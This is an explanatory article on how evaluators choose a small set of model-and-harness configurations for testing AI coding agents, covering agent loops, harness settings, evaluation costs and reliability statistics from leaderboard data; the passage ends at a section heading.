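# Choosing a Small Set of Model and Harness Configurations for Agent Evaluation

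## What a model and harness configuration is

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by taking actions, such as reading files, running commands or browsing web pages, until it finishes or something stops it. The model alone only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, gives it instructions and tools, carries out the actions it requests, and controls how much of the earlier work it sees. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, defines an agent as a model plus a harness, and the harness as everything except the model.

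Evaluators run agents on sets of tasks and record how often they succeed, what they cost and how they fail. The same model can do better or worse in a different harness, so evaluators test the two together as a configuration. A configuration is one model, at a stated version and reasoning-effort setting (how much the model reasons before it acts), in one harness with one fixed group of settings. There are far more configurations than anyone can practically test, so evaluators have to choose a few, and their choice limits what the results can show. Most of the evidence on how to choose comes from coding agents, and so do the examples here unless the text names another field.

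Many papers call the harness a "scaffold". An "evaluation harness" is a different program, which runs finished agents on a benchmark's tasks and scores them. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) uses "harness" for that program and "scaffold" for the software around the model, so readers have to check which meaning applies in each paper.

### One task through the agent loop

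Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* follows a small task through Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A user asks the agent to fix the failing tests in auth.ts. The task takes four turns, and in each one the harness determines something that affects the outcome.

Before the model responds, the harness builds a prompt from a system prompt (standing instructions), a definition of every available tool, the conversation so far and the user's request. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) lists what Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, places ahead of the request: a description of the restricted area where shell commands run, rules on when to ask for permission, any instructions from the user's own files, and the current folder and shell. Even a one-line request therefore reaches the model as part of a long prompt. Codex also ships separate base instructions for particular models,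 so an evaluator who changes only the model may also change the prompt.

The model's first output is a request to run the test command. The model can request only the tools the harness offers, and the number varies widely. Mini-SWE-agent, a research harness of roughly 100 lines, offers only a command shell. Barbaste and colleagues counted 43 tools in a copy of Claude Code's source that circulated in March 2026. In *Inside the Scaffold*, Rombaut (2026) found between 0 and 37 tools across thirteen open-source coding agents. Aider, in which the user does the navigating, had none.

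Next the harness decides whether to run the command, ask a person, or refuse. After a refusal in Claude Code, the model receives a rejection message and usually tries another approach or reports that it cannot continue. Anthropic's Agent SDK, a package for running Claude Code's loop from other programs, has a "default" permission mode that denies any tool not approved in advance, unless the programmer has supplied a function to answer the request. An evaluator who overlooks this in unattended tests can blame the model for tasks that failed because the harness refused a tool.

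In the example, the command runs and three tests fail. The harness appends that output to the prompt and queries the model again. On the second turn, the model reads auth.ts and its test file. On the third, it edits auth.ts and reruns the tests, which now pass. Every result makes the prompt longer, and the model's context window limits how much text it can take in at once. Near the limit, Claude Code and Codex both compact the conversation, replacing older messages with something shorter. Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in a session may be lost in compaction. Rombaut found seven different compaction strategies in the thirteen agents, while mini-SWE-agent keeps the full history. A four-turn task is too short for compaction to matter, but on a task of several hundred turns, two harnesses can leave the same model with quite different records of its own work.

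On the fourth turn the model writes a closing message and requests no tool. That ends the loop in Claude Code, and Codex has the same rule. Limits on turns or spending can also end the loop, but Anthropic's SDK sets neither unless the programmer adds one. A cap of two tool-using turns would have stopped this run before the edit, and the benchmark would have recorded a failure even though the model was one step from the fix. Some harnesses can instead continue after the model has tried to finish. Hermes, an open-source harness from Nous Research, for example, has a check that can keep the loop going.

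### The inner and the outer harness

Some of these decisions come with the product, while others are left to whoever installs it. *Toward Evidence-Based Agentic Software Engineering* (Baltes and Treude, 2026) uses "inner harness" for the code that ships with the product, including the built-in system prompt and tool definitions, and "outer harness" for what users add. *Harness engineering for coding agent users* (Böckeler, 2026) had made the same distinction some months earlier, using rings with the model at the centre, the builder's harness around it and the user's harness outermost.

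In Claude Code, the outer harness includes CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for the project. It also includes skills (instructions that load when a task needs them), hooks (scripts triggered at fixed points, for instance to block a command before it runs) and connections to outside services. A software team may have spent months on these, but a benchmark run usually has none of them.

The inner harness changes whenever the vendor releases an update. Baltes and Treude cite a study that found between 1.5 and 18 releases a week across five harnesses, so "Claude Code" without a version number does not identify a specific inner harness. The outer harness can be configured in a very large number of ways. Anthropic's documentation listed 185 settings keys for Claude Code in October 2026. If each were a yes-or-no choice, there would be 2^185 combinations, about 5 × 10^55, not counting differences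 in the contents of CLAUDE.md.

"The default settings" is an incomplete description of a configuration because defaults vary. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, interactive terminal sessions from version 2.1.283 onward start in a mode where a classifier reviews most actions and blocks risky ones. Earlier versions started that way only on certain paid plans. The SDK's "default" permission mode behaves differently, as the example showed. The default model also depends on the user's login method and subscription. A usable record of a default gives the harness version, the date, how the evaluator launched the program and the exact model.

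Researchers seldom publish such records. Baltes and Treude examined 325 experiments from 146 peer-reviewed papers on coding agents, using language models for most of the annotation. The papers gave an exact version for every harness in only 15 experiments, and the run dates in only five. The review did not cover linked code repositories, which may contain some of the missing versions.

### Three families

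It helps to sort configurations into three families.

- **Open-source configurations** pair an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, with a harness whose code is public. Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder in OpenCode, a widely used open-source coding agent, is one.
- **Vendor-default configurations** pair a vendor's model with the same vendor's harness and leave the shipped settings alone. Examples are Claude in Claude Code, OpenAI's models in Codex CLI, and Gemini in Antigravity CLI, the closed program with which Google is replacing its open-source Gemini CLI.
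- **Developer-tool configurations** are coding products or third-party harnesses as working developers set them up, often with a menu of models. Cursor and GitHub Copilot are the familiar names.

The labels are ambiguous because "open" can describe either the model or the harness. A company can publish a model's weights and keep its harness closed, or do the reverse, and users can then combine models and harnesses as they like. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, and Pedoeem (2026) describes running it inside Claude Code, whose source Anthropic does not publish. Moonshot encourages this, and Kimi's guide *Claude Code* explains how to redirect the program's model requests to Moonshot's own service. Docker documents a similar setup for Qwen3-Coder and Devstral Small 2 running on the user's own machine.

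Closed models can also run in other companies' harnesses. LiteLLM's *Use Claude Code with Non-Anthropic Models* gives the commands for running OpenAI's GPT-6.1 and Google's Gemini models in Claude Code through a proxy that translates between the two companies' formats. OpenCode accepts both commercial and open-weight models. Codex CLI's code is public, and InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) notes that it can run any model behind a compatible interface.

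Two tests classify the mixed cases. A configuration is vendor-default if one company makes both the model and the harness and the settings are as shipped, whether or not the code is public. It is open-source if the weights and the harness code are both open. A configuration that passes both tests carries both labels but counts once in the set. One that passes neither belongs with the developer tools, since a user put the combination together.

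| Configuration | Open weights | Public harness code | Same maker | Family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude in Claude Code, as shipped | No | No | Yes | Vendor-default |
| OpenAI model in Codex CLI, as shipped | No | Yes | Yes | Vendor-default |
| Qwen3-Coder in Qwen Code, as shipped | Yes | Yes | Yes | Vendor-default and open-source |
| Qwen3-Coder in OpenCode | Yes | Yes | No | Open-source |
| Kimi K3 in Claude Code | Yes | No | No | Developer-tool |
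| Closed commercial model in OpenCode | No | Yes | No | Developer-tool |
| Claude in Claude Code with a team's own hooks and CLAUDE.md | No | No | Yes | Developer-tool |

The last row is still a native pairing (a model in its own maker's harness), but with the team's additions it no longer represents what Anthropic ships.

Any published result should include the middle columns of the table, because the family name doesn't show whether the evaluator controls the model or the harness. With Kimi K3 in Claude Code, the evaluator can keep a copy of the weights indefinitely but cannot inspect or modify the harness's source. With a closed model in OpenCode, the evaluator can keep the harness fixed, but the model may change. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace the weights behind an unchanged name without notice. They also found that a service reselling access to many models could,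 by default, serve differently compressed versions under one name. Downloadable weights protect against these changes only if the evaluator runs them, or at least checks which version the host is running.

### The size of the full grid

The obvious way to compare configurations would be to run every model in every harness. The number of trials, where a trial is one attempt by one configuration at one task, is

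trials = models × harnesses × tasks × repeats.

Testing ten models in seven harnesses on 300 tasks, and running each task three times, takes 10 × 7 × 300 × 3 = 63,000 trials. None of these numbers is unusually large. Seven harnesses is a short list, since Barbaste and colleagues found more than two dozen actively maintained ones in July 2026 beyond the eleven they studied. Repeats are needed because an agent can pass a task once and fail it the next time with nothing changed. Testing each model at a second reasoning-effort setting doubles the total to 126,000, and testing with one harness setting both on and off doubles it again.

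In 2025, Kapoor and colleagues ran 21,730 trials, which they call rollouts, for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a project led from Princeton University. They tested 9 models on 9 benchmarks covering coding, web navigation, scientific research and customer service. The trials cost about $40,000 in total, or $1.84 each. At that rate, the 63,000-trial grid would cost about $116,000.

The average is only a rough guide, though. Kapoor and colleagues included some very cheap models, such as Gemini 2.0 Flash, which cost $0.10 per million input tokens (the word fragments that models read and providers bill for), compared with $15 for Claude Opus 4.1. The average cost per evaluation also varied by benchmark, though less widely, from $13 on ScienceAgentBench, a set of data-analysis tasks, to more than $450 on Online Mind2Web, a set of tasks on live websites. A grid of expensive models on long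 tasks would cost several times the estimate.

HAL tested only a small share of the possible combinations. Kirgis (2025), in *A Few Insights from the Analysis of Over 2,000 AI Agent Logs*, counts ten harnesses in the project. Ten harnesses and nine benchmarks allow 90 pairings, of which the 2025 paper lists 13, one or two per benchmark. Many of the gaps are harmless, since a harness built to drive a web browser, for example, isn't suited to a programming contest. Other gaps are due to cost. The team left Claude Opus 4.1 out of Online Mind2Web because it expected that run alone to cost about $20,000, half of what the entire project spent, and ran the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4 instead.

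The team then had to drop one of the 13 pairings because a harness for TAU-bench, the customer-service benchmark, had actual test examples in its prompt. They discovered this only after paying for the runs, so a budget for a small set of configurations needs some slack for such accidents. Time is an easier constraint than money. The team cut evaluations from weeks to hours by spreading the work over hundreds of virtual machines, but this doesn't reduce the charge for each model call.

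The results on Princeton University's *HAL* leaderboard date from 2025. By November 2026 the site listed 26,597 rollouts, but the team had stopped adding new models to work on measuring reliability, including how consistently an agent behaves. The most recent Claude model among the site's top performers is Claude Opus 4.5, several releases behind the current ones. The leaderboard is now of little use for choosing a model, but its cost figures and published logs are still some of the best material for planning an evaluation.

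## What the result is meant to show, and how many harnesses that needs

An evaluator should choose configurations based on the conclusion the results have to support. Suppose two models solve 62% and 58% of a benchmark's tasks in the same harness. A company choosing which of these two configurations to deploy can act on the result if the gap is larger than the noise. Someone who wants to know which model is better learns much less, because the order could reverse in another harness. Most evaluations are meant to support one of four claims, and each claim needs different configurations.

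| Claim | Configurations to test | Harnesses needed |
|---|---|---|
| One model is better than another | Every model in the same set of harnesses | Several |
| One system is the best to deploy | Each candidate exactly as it would be deployed | One per candidate |
| A change helps agents in general | Varied configurations, each with and without the change | Several, with more than one model |
| This is the most a model can do | The model in strong harnesses, each adjusted to suit it | As many strong ones as the budget allows |

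### Choosing a system or ranking models

A team choosing a coding agent has the easiest job because it only needs to test each candidate with the model, harness version, settings and instruction files it would use. If a model does well only because its harness suits it, the score should include that advantage, since the team will benefit from it too. The team has no reason to run Claude in Codex CLI unless it would consider deploying that pairing.

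The top-scoring configuration's result doesn't show whether the model or the harness put it ahead. To rank models, the evaluator has to run all of them in the same harnesses and count an advantage that appears in only one harness as error. The position paper *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that people read the same score as a property of the model, as a measure of the field's progress and as a property of the whole agent. Only the last reading is well defined without further data.

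### Testing whether a change helps agents in general

Researchers often want to know whether a new tool, prompt or compaction method helps agents in general. To find out, they run each configuration with and without the change on the same tasks and record the difference. The configurations should vary in whatever might alter the effect, so they should include models from different developers and harnesses that work in different ways.

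Running more tasks in one configuration gives a more precise estimate of the effect there, but doesn't show how the effect varies across configurations. Suppose a change adds 4 points on average and its effect has a standard deviation of 4 points across configurations. About one configuration in six would gain nothing or get worse. An evaluator who picked one of those would reject a useful change, no matter how many tasks the test included. Averaging over four configurations picked at random would reduce the standard error from this variation to 2 points.

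Trying many changes and keeping the ones that appear to work adds its own bias. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) considers a harmful change whose true effect is as large as the noise in the test. If the change lowers the score by 2 points and the noise has a standard deviation of 2 points, about 16% of tests will show an improvement by luck. In those tests, the measured effect is on average about 3 points too high, so the evaluator sees a gain of roughly 1 point and adopts the harmful change.

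### Finding the most a model can do

Safety evaluators often need to know whether a skilled user could get a model to do something dangerous. A weak harness can hide that ability. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls the search for such abilities capability elicitation. The aim is to find the score that a motivated bad actor could probably reach by fine-tuning the model, improving its prompts or letting it compute for longer. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the EU's AI Code of Practice requires signatories to match their elicitation to both what potential misusers could do and how the model is expected to be used. The institute lists scaffolding and tools among the things to adapt.

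Supporting this claim requires the strongest harnesses available, rather than an average over typical ones. The model maker's own harness is an obvious candidate, but it isn't always the strongest. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found that neither Claude Code nor Codex beat METR's default harnesses for the two models it tested. The search for a stronger harness also has no natural end, since someone can always find another way to improve a model's performance. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* leaves open how much effort is enough.

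If an evaluator tries several harnesses and reports the best score, that score will probably overstate the configuration's true success rate. Every measured score depends partly on luck, such as a set of tasks that happened to suit the configuration, and picking the highest score favours configurations that were lucky as well as those that are good.

*Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives the size of the error for the simplest case, in which all N candidates are equally good and their errors are independent:

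average overstatement = σ × m_N

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise in one score, and m_N is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. m_N is about 0.56 for two candidates, 0.85 for three, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten. Suppose five harnesses all give a model a true success rate of 60%, and the evaluator runs each once on 100 tasks. Then σ is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or about 4.9 points, so the best of the five will score about 65.7% on average. This is an upper estimate if the harnesses share tasks, because an easy set of tasks then raises all five scores together without widening the gaps between them.

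The effect also shows up on public leaderboards. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) studied 173 entries on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks. Most of the leading entries name both a model and a harness. Two entries tied for first at 79.2%, and an estimated 0.9 points of that score came from luck. The top score rose 13 times during 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. Across 14 benchmarks, the estimated inflation of the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, with the largest figure on a benchmark of only 50 tasks. These estimates cover luck in the choice of tasks but not variation between reruns, which would add to the inflation.

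Halving the inflation by adding tasks takes about four times as many. An easier remedy is to choose the best harness on one half of the tasks and report its score on the other half. When Xu and colleagues split benchmarks this way, the winner's scores on the two halves differed by 2.38 points on average. The held-out score is a fair estimate of how well the model does in the chosen harness, but the model's limit may be higher because an untried harness may be better.

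### Generalizability theory from the beginning

According to the table above, ranking models takes "several" harnesses. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book on measuring behaviour, provides a way to estimate how many.

Suppose every pupil in an essay exam answers the same questions, and the same teachers mark every answer. A strict teacher lowers all the marks without changing the pupils' ranking, but a teacher who likes one pupil's style does change it. Adding more teachers fixes this because their preferences tend to cancel out, while adding more questions doesn't, because the same teacher will favour the same pupil on each one. If the pupils differ in which topics they know, however, the exam needs more questions.

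For agents, the models are the pupils, the tasks are the questions and the harnesses are the teachers. The theory divides the variation in scores among these sources and their combinations. The evaluator then decides which variation is signal, meaning the differences that the claim is about, and which is noise that could change the ranking. Reliability is the signal's share:

reliability = signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance)

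Reliability runs from 0 to 1. Under the theory's assumptions, it equals the squared correlation between the measured scores and the scores we would get by averaging over every task and harness of the same kind. The same data can therefore have high reliability for one claim and low for another.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, apply the theory to agents. Their formula for ranking models on one benchmark is:

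reliability = σ²_M / (σ²_M + σ²_IM/n_i + σ²_MA/n_a + σ²_res/(n_i·n_a))

- **n_i** is the number of tasks and **n_a** the number of harnesses.
- **σ²_M** is the variance between models in average performance over all tasks and harnesses. This is the signal.
- **σ²_IM** is the variance from models being better at some tasks than at others. More tasks average it out.
- **σ²_MA** is the variance from the model–harness interaction, meaning that some harnesses suit some models better than others. More harnesses average it out, and more tasks have no effect on it.
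- **σ²_res** is everything left over, including chance in a single trial and any advantage specific to one model in one harness on one task. Both more tasks and more harnesses reduce it.

The variances are on the log-odds scale, where 0 stands for a 50% chance of success, 1 for about 73% and 2 for about 88%. On this scale the leftover variance is fixed at π²/3, or about 3.29.

The formula has no term for how good a harness is overall, because a harness that raises or lowers every model's score by the same amount doesn't change their order. This holds only if every model runs in the same harnesses. If one model runs in a strong harness and another in a weak one, the measured gap between the models includes the difference between the harnesses.

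For illustration, suppose σ²_M = 1, σ²_IM = 1, σ²_MA = 0.5 and σ²_res = 3.29. With one harness and 100 tasks, the reliability is 1 / (1 + 0.01 + 0.5 + 0.033), or about 0.65. Nearly all the noise comes from the model–harness interaction, which contributes 0.5.

| Harnesses | Tasks | Trials per model | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 400 | 400 | 0.66 |
| 1 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 0.67 |
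| 2 | 100 | 200 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 33 | 99 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 100 | 300 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 100 | 500 | 0.90 |

Quadrupling the number of tasks raises reliability by about 0.01. Spreading roughly the original 100 trials over three harnesses, with 33 tasks in each, raises it from 0.65 to 0.81. The formula doesn't include the work of setting up two more harnesses.

With plenty of tasks, the terms divided by n_i almost vanish, and the formula rearranges into a planning rule for a target reliability R:

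harnesses needed ≈ (σ²_MA / σ²_M) × R / (1 − R)

In the example, the ratio of variances is 0.5, so a reliability of 0.8 requires about two harnesses and 0.9 requires about five. If the model–harness interaction were as large as the differences between models, the same targets would require four and nine harnesses.

### What the leaderboard data show

Hardy and colleagues estimated real values from 29,923 trials on HAL's nine benchmarks. The data cover 13 harnesses and 54 models, counting each reasoning-effort setting separately.

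In the study, reliability differed widely between two of the four claims. For ranking fixed systems, each a model in a particular harness, reliability ranged from 0.935 to 0.994. For ranking the underlying models, it ranged from 0.148 to 0.841.

The two ranges differ because the formula for systems counts the harness's own quality and the model–harness interaction as signal. The remaining noise all depends on the tasks, so adding tasks reduces all of it. If harnesses in the illustrative example also differ in quality, with a variance of 0.5, and in which tasks they suit, with a variance of 1, the same 100 tasks rank systems with a reliability of about 0.97, compared with 0.65 for models in one harness.

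| Benchmark | Tasks | Harnesses in the data | Reliability for systems | Reliability for models | For models, unlimited tasks | Harnesses for 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | 3 | 0.972 | 0.841 | 0.892 | 1 |
| SciCode | 65 | 3 | 0.975 | 0.811 | 0.840 | 1 |
| ScienceAgentBench | 102 | 2 | 0.987 | 0.628 | 0.683 | 2 |
| τ-bench Airline | 50 | 3 | 0.944 | 0.572 | 0.669 | 2 |
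| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 | 2 | 0.993 | 0.543 | 0.552 | 4 |
| USACO | 307 | 2 | 0.994 | 0.375 | 0.377 | 7 |
| GAIA | 165 | 2 | 0.990 | 0.318 | 0.325 | 9 |
| AssistantBench | 33 | 2 | 0.935 | 0.182 | 0.210 | 16 |
| Online-Mind2Web | 300 | 2 | 0.974 | 0.148 | 0.153 | 23 |

The reliabilities are Hardy and colleagues' estimates. The last column applies the planning rule to them, assuming plenty of tasks and rounding up. The calculation also assumes that the model figures are for a ranking made in one harness, because the variance shares in the paper's appendix reproduce those figures when n_a is 1.

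Unlimited tasks would add at most about 0.10 to the reliability of any model ranking. The largest gain would be on τ-bench Airline, the customer-service benchmark. Online-Mind2Web, which already has 300 tasks, would gain only 0.005, so an evaluator who wants to rank models on it should spend any extra money on harnesses.

Hardy and colleagues also introduce inter-scaffold reliability, which measures how closely two harnesses agree on the ranking of the same models on the same tasks. It resembles the agreement between two teachers who mark the same exam:

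inter-scaffold reliability = (σ²_M + σ²_IM/n_i) / (σ²_M + σ²_IM/n_i + σ²_MA + σ²_res/n_i)

The models' task-specific strengths, σ²_IM, now count as signal because both harnesses are run on the same tasks. The estimates ranged from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of published papers. A low value means the choice of harness can change which model appears best, even if each harness gives stable results on its own.

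These numbers are much less certain than their three decimal places suggest. Six of the nine benchmarks had only two harnesses and the others had three, which is too few to estimate reliably how harnesses vary. The 95% interval for inter-scaffold reliability runs from 0.004 to 0.577 on Online-Mind2Web and from 0.631 to 0.947 on CORE-Bench Hard. On USACO, a set of programming-contest problems, the data contain 14 model–harness pairs for 13 models, so only one model ran in both harnesses. The counts in the last column of the table are therefore precise enough to tell "one or two" from "many", but not to use a number such as 23 as an exact target.

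The harnesses were not a random sample either. Benchmark developers built many of them for their own benchmarks, and 11 of the 13 were used on only one benchmark. Reliability also depends on which models are compared. σ²_M is small when the models have similar ability, so a benchmark that reliably ranked an older, more varied group may fail to separate today's leading models.

It remains unclear whether models or harnesses matter more overall. Hardy and colleagues pooled the nine benchmarks and found about even odds that models varied more than harnesses in average performance. In a separate analysis of HAL data, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues conclude that in some cases asking which harness is running makes nearly as much sense as asking which model is. The pooled analysis gives clearer evidence about individual tasks, with an 84% probability that harnesses differ more than models in which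 tasks they help with. Two harnesses with the same overall score may therefore succeed on quite different tasks.

Evaluators can also improve a ranking by adding benchmarks, but only if the claim is about agent tasks in general and not one kind of work, such as coding. Hardy and colleagues project that spreading a fixed number of tasks over all nine benchmarks would raise the reliability of the model ranking from about 0.44 to 0.75. About 14 tasks per benchmark would give a reliability of 0.71 and cost $8,144, compared with more than $47,000 for the full set.

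All of these figures concern rankings. A claim that a model scores above a fixed level, such as a safety threshold, is harder to support. A generous harness or an easy set of tasks raises every score, which doesn't change the ranking but can lift a model above that level. Hardy and colleagues found that absolute scores were less reliable than rankings on all nine benchmarks, with reliability close to zero on several. They concluded that the HAL data could not support reliable absolute scores for models. This matters most in the search for a model's maximum, which evaluators often compare with a threshold.

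### One locked harness or a factorial design

Zhang, Xu and colleagues propose two valid ways to compare models. The evaluator can run every model in one specified harness (locking the harness) or run every model in every harness of a chosen set (a factorial design). In both cases, they want evaluators to describe the harness in full.

Locking the harness costs less and removes the unfairness of giving competitors different harnesses. It produces a sound ranking for that harness, but it doesn't measure how the models would rank in another harness or how much each would gain from one that suited it better. In the formula, n_a is fixed at 1, so the result includes the full model–harness interaction.

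A locked harness can also handle so much of the task that the choice of model barely affects the score. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues report an example in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026). In their benchmark, ComtradeBench, agents collect records from a simulated data service that is deliberately unreliable. The standard harness retried failed requests, removed duplicates, fetched every page and submitted the result. Kimi and Claude both averaged 97.5 out of 100, and a simple script with no language model got 96.8.

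The scoring was also faulty, because it checked the format of the submission and not whether the records were correct. When the researchers gave the decisions back to the models and scored the records against the correct ones, eight models scored from 0.974 for Claude Fable 5 to 0.000 for two older open-weight models. Neither repair was enough alone. They conclude that a score describes the model only if the harness leaves the model the decisions the benchmark is supposed to measure, and that otherwise it describes the system. Before locking a harness, an evaluator can check for this by running a script with no model in it, or a very weak model, and seeing whether the score drops.

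A factorial design measures the interaction between model and harness directly. The smallest version runs two models in each of two harnesses, for four configurations. The evaluator keeps the task order, environment, scoring script, model settings and stopping rules the same. The harnesses should differ in something likely to affect the results, such as how they compress the context or recover from errors. Zhang, Xu and colleagues recommend reporting the size of the interaction, how often two models swap places in the ranking, and how much scores vary across harnesses for each model and across models for each harness.

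They ran a larger version themselves, with three models (GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1) in three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. They ran each configuration twice. Changing the harness moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within a harness moved it by 2.5 to 5 points. The variance across harnesses was 7.8 times the variance across models.

That ratio depends heavily on which models and harnesses the researchers chose. They picked models with nearly equal scores on a coding leaderboard and built harnesses that ranged from a bare loop to one with retries, self-checks and the ability to return to an earlier state. Similar models and very different harnesses will almost inevitably produce a high ratio, and the researchers don't present 7.8 as a general figure. Averaged over the three harnesses, the models scored 57.2%, 58.2% and 59.0%. The experiment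 is good evidence that harness features matter on these coding tasks, but it provides little evidence about which of the three models is best.

A factorial design also has limits. Extending its results to other harnesses requires assuming that the tested ones are typical, which is hard to check because there is no agreed way to measure how different two harnesses are. The standard measure of interaction tends to be too high in small grids, so Zhang, Xu and colleagues advise reporting it with an interval or a corrected measure. When two harnesses differ in many ways, identifying which difference affected the results takes further runs that change one feature at a time.

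## The price, control and weak points of open-source configurations

To find out which harness feature changed a score, an evaluator has to vary only that feature. This requires access to the harness's code and a model that doesn't change between runs. An open-source configuration provides both and is often cheap to run, but open-source models are usually weaker than the best commercial ones, and some do very badly in particular harnesses.

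### What the evaluator controls

In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used this access to test harness features separately. They added one feature at a time to mini-SWE-agent and ran each version with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model, on ProgramBench. Its 200 tasks ask an agent to write a program that behaves like an existing one. Adding tools for reading and editing files raised the score by 3.54 points. Adding context compression cut prompt tokens by 77% but lowered the score by 3.85 points. With a closed harness, outsiders can test only the features the vendor lets them switch on and off.

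An evaluator who saves a copy of the weights can also check an old result years later, for example after finding a scoring bug. The logs can be more complete too, because someone running an open-weight model can save all the text it produces, while commercial providers often hide a model's reasoning and report only how many tokens it used.

Two runs can still differ because a model usually picks each token at random from the likely candidates. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Hu and colleagues set it to 0, so the model always picks the most likely token. Even then, tiny rounding differences in the computation can change a token, and an early change can alter what the agent does afterwards. Open-source configurations therefore need repeated runs like any others, but the evaluator can rule out a change of model or harness as the cause of a difference.

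### Local and hosted models

That guarantee depends on where the model runs. Evaluators can run open weights on their own hardware or pay a hosting company by the token. In *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses*, Park, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3.8-27B themselves with vLLM, an open-source program for serving models. At 16 bits each, 27 billion parameters take about 54 GB of memory, which fits on one large data-centre GPU. MiniMax M2.5 has 228.7 billion parameters and would take about 457 GB, so many evaluators pay a host for models of that size.

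Two hosts offering the same model may give different results, partly because some store the weights at lower numerical precision. At 4 bits per parameter, MiniMax M2.5 shrinks to about 114 GB, but the rounding can make the model less accurate. A host may also limit output to fewer tokens than the model supports, which can cut off a long answer or a large file edit. The host's software also converts the model's raw text into tool requests, and a fault in that conversion can be mistaken for the model's inability to use tools.

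In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) accessed their models through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to different hosts. They used the default temperature and output limit, and they warn that the defaults, the route and even the model version can change between runs. They didn't run the same weights at two hosts, so their results don't show how much the choice of host matters. An evaluator using a hosted model should specify one host, turn off automatic switching, set the temperature and output limit explicitly, and record the numerical precision if the host discloses it.

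An evaluator who runs the model locally no longer depends on a host, but has to make these choices and pay for the hardware. A GPU costs the same per hour whether it is busy or idle, so local serving is cheapest for evaluators who can keep the GPU busy.

### The cost of one task

A model has no memory between calls, so the harness sends the whole conversation each time. Providers keep recently processed input in a cache and charge much less to read it again. Park and colleagues give the cost of one call as:

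cost = p_r·R + p_w·W + p_u·U + p_o·O

- **R** is the number of input tokens read from the cache.
- **W** is the number of new input tokens that the provider processes and stores in the cache.
- **U** is the number of new input tokens that it processes without storing.
- **O** is the number of output tokens, including reasoning.
- **p_r**, **p_w**, **p_u** and **p_o** are the prices per token of each kind.

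The cost of a task is the sum over all its calls.

Suppose a coding task takes 40 calls and starts with a prompt of 12,000 tokens. Park and colleagues measured similar totals for the built-in instructions and tool definitions in Claude Code (12,800 tokens) and Codex (11,400). Each call produces 500 tokens of output, and each tool result adds 1,500 tokens to the conversation. Each call after the first therefore includes 2,000 new tokens, and the provider reads everything before them from the cache.

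The cached input for the whole task is 39 × 12,000 + 2,000 × (0 + 1 + … + 38) = 1.95 million tokens. The table shows what the task costs with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a cheap open-weight model, and with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

| | Tokens | DeepSeek price per million | DeepSeek cost | Opus price per million | Opus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input | 1,950,000 | $0.028 | $0.0546 | $0.20 | $0.39 |
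| New input, stored in the cache | 90,000 | $0.14 | $0.0126 | $5.00 | $0.45 |
| Output | 20,000 | $0.28 | $0.0056 | $20.00 | $0.40 |
| Total | | | $0.0728 | | $1.24 |

The DeepSeek prices come from *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026). The Opus prices come from Park and colleagues, minus the 10% surcharge they paid to use the model through Amazon. Opus costs about 17 times as much as DeepSeek for this task.

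Longer tasks cost disproportionately more because each call rereads a longer conversation. Doubling the number of calls from 40 to 80 multiplies the Opus cost by about 2.5, to $3.07. Cached input made up as much as 73% of the cost of the longest coding sessions that Park and colleagues analysed.

A harness that prevents caching can make a task much more expensive. If every input token were billed at full price, the same 40-call task would cost $8.56 with Opus and $0.29 with DeepSeek. *FrontierHarness Eval*, a test by the company Runta of Kimi K3 in 12 harness configurations, found that on successful tasks the median share of input read from the cache ranged from 67.8% in Claude Code to 88.0% in Codex. At Kimi K3's list prices, a fall from 88% to 68% would raise the cost of the 40-call task from $1.57 to $2.67.

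DeepSeek's model is cheaper but also weaker. In Yao and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-V4-Flash averaged 65.8 out of 100 across seven harnesses, compared with 70.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They tested no Anthropic models, and OpenAI has since released the GPT-6 series, so the gap to the best current models is probably larger. The strongest open-weight models are still some months behind the strongest commercial ones.

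Open weights don't guarantee a low price. In the harness OpenClaw, Yao and colleagues paid an estimated $0.31 per task for the open-weight Kimi K3 and $0.32 for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Luna, a small commercial model, cost about $0.01 per task, half as much as DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and scored a point higher. An evaluator who only needs to keep costs low should therefore consider small commercial models too. Open weights are worth requiring when the evaluator needs the model to stay unchanged.

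### How much the harness changes the bill

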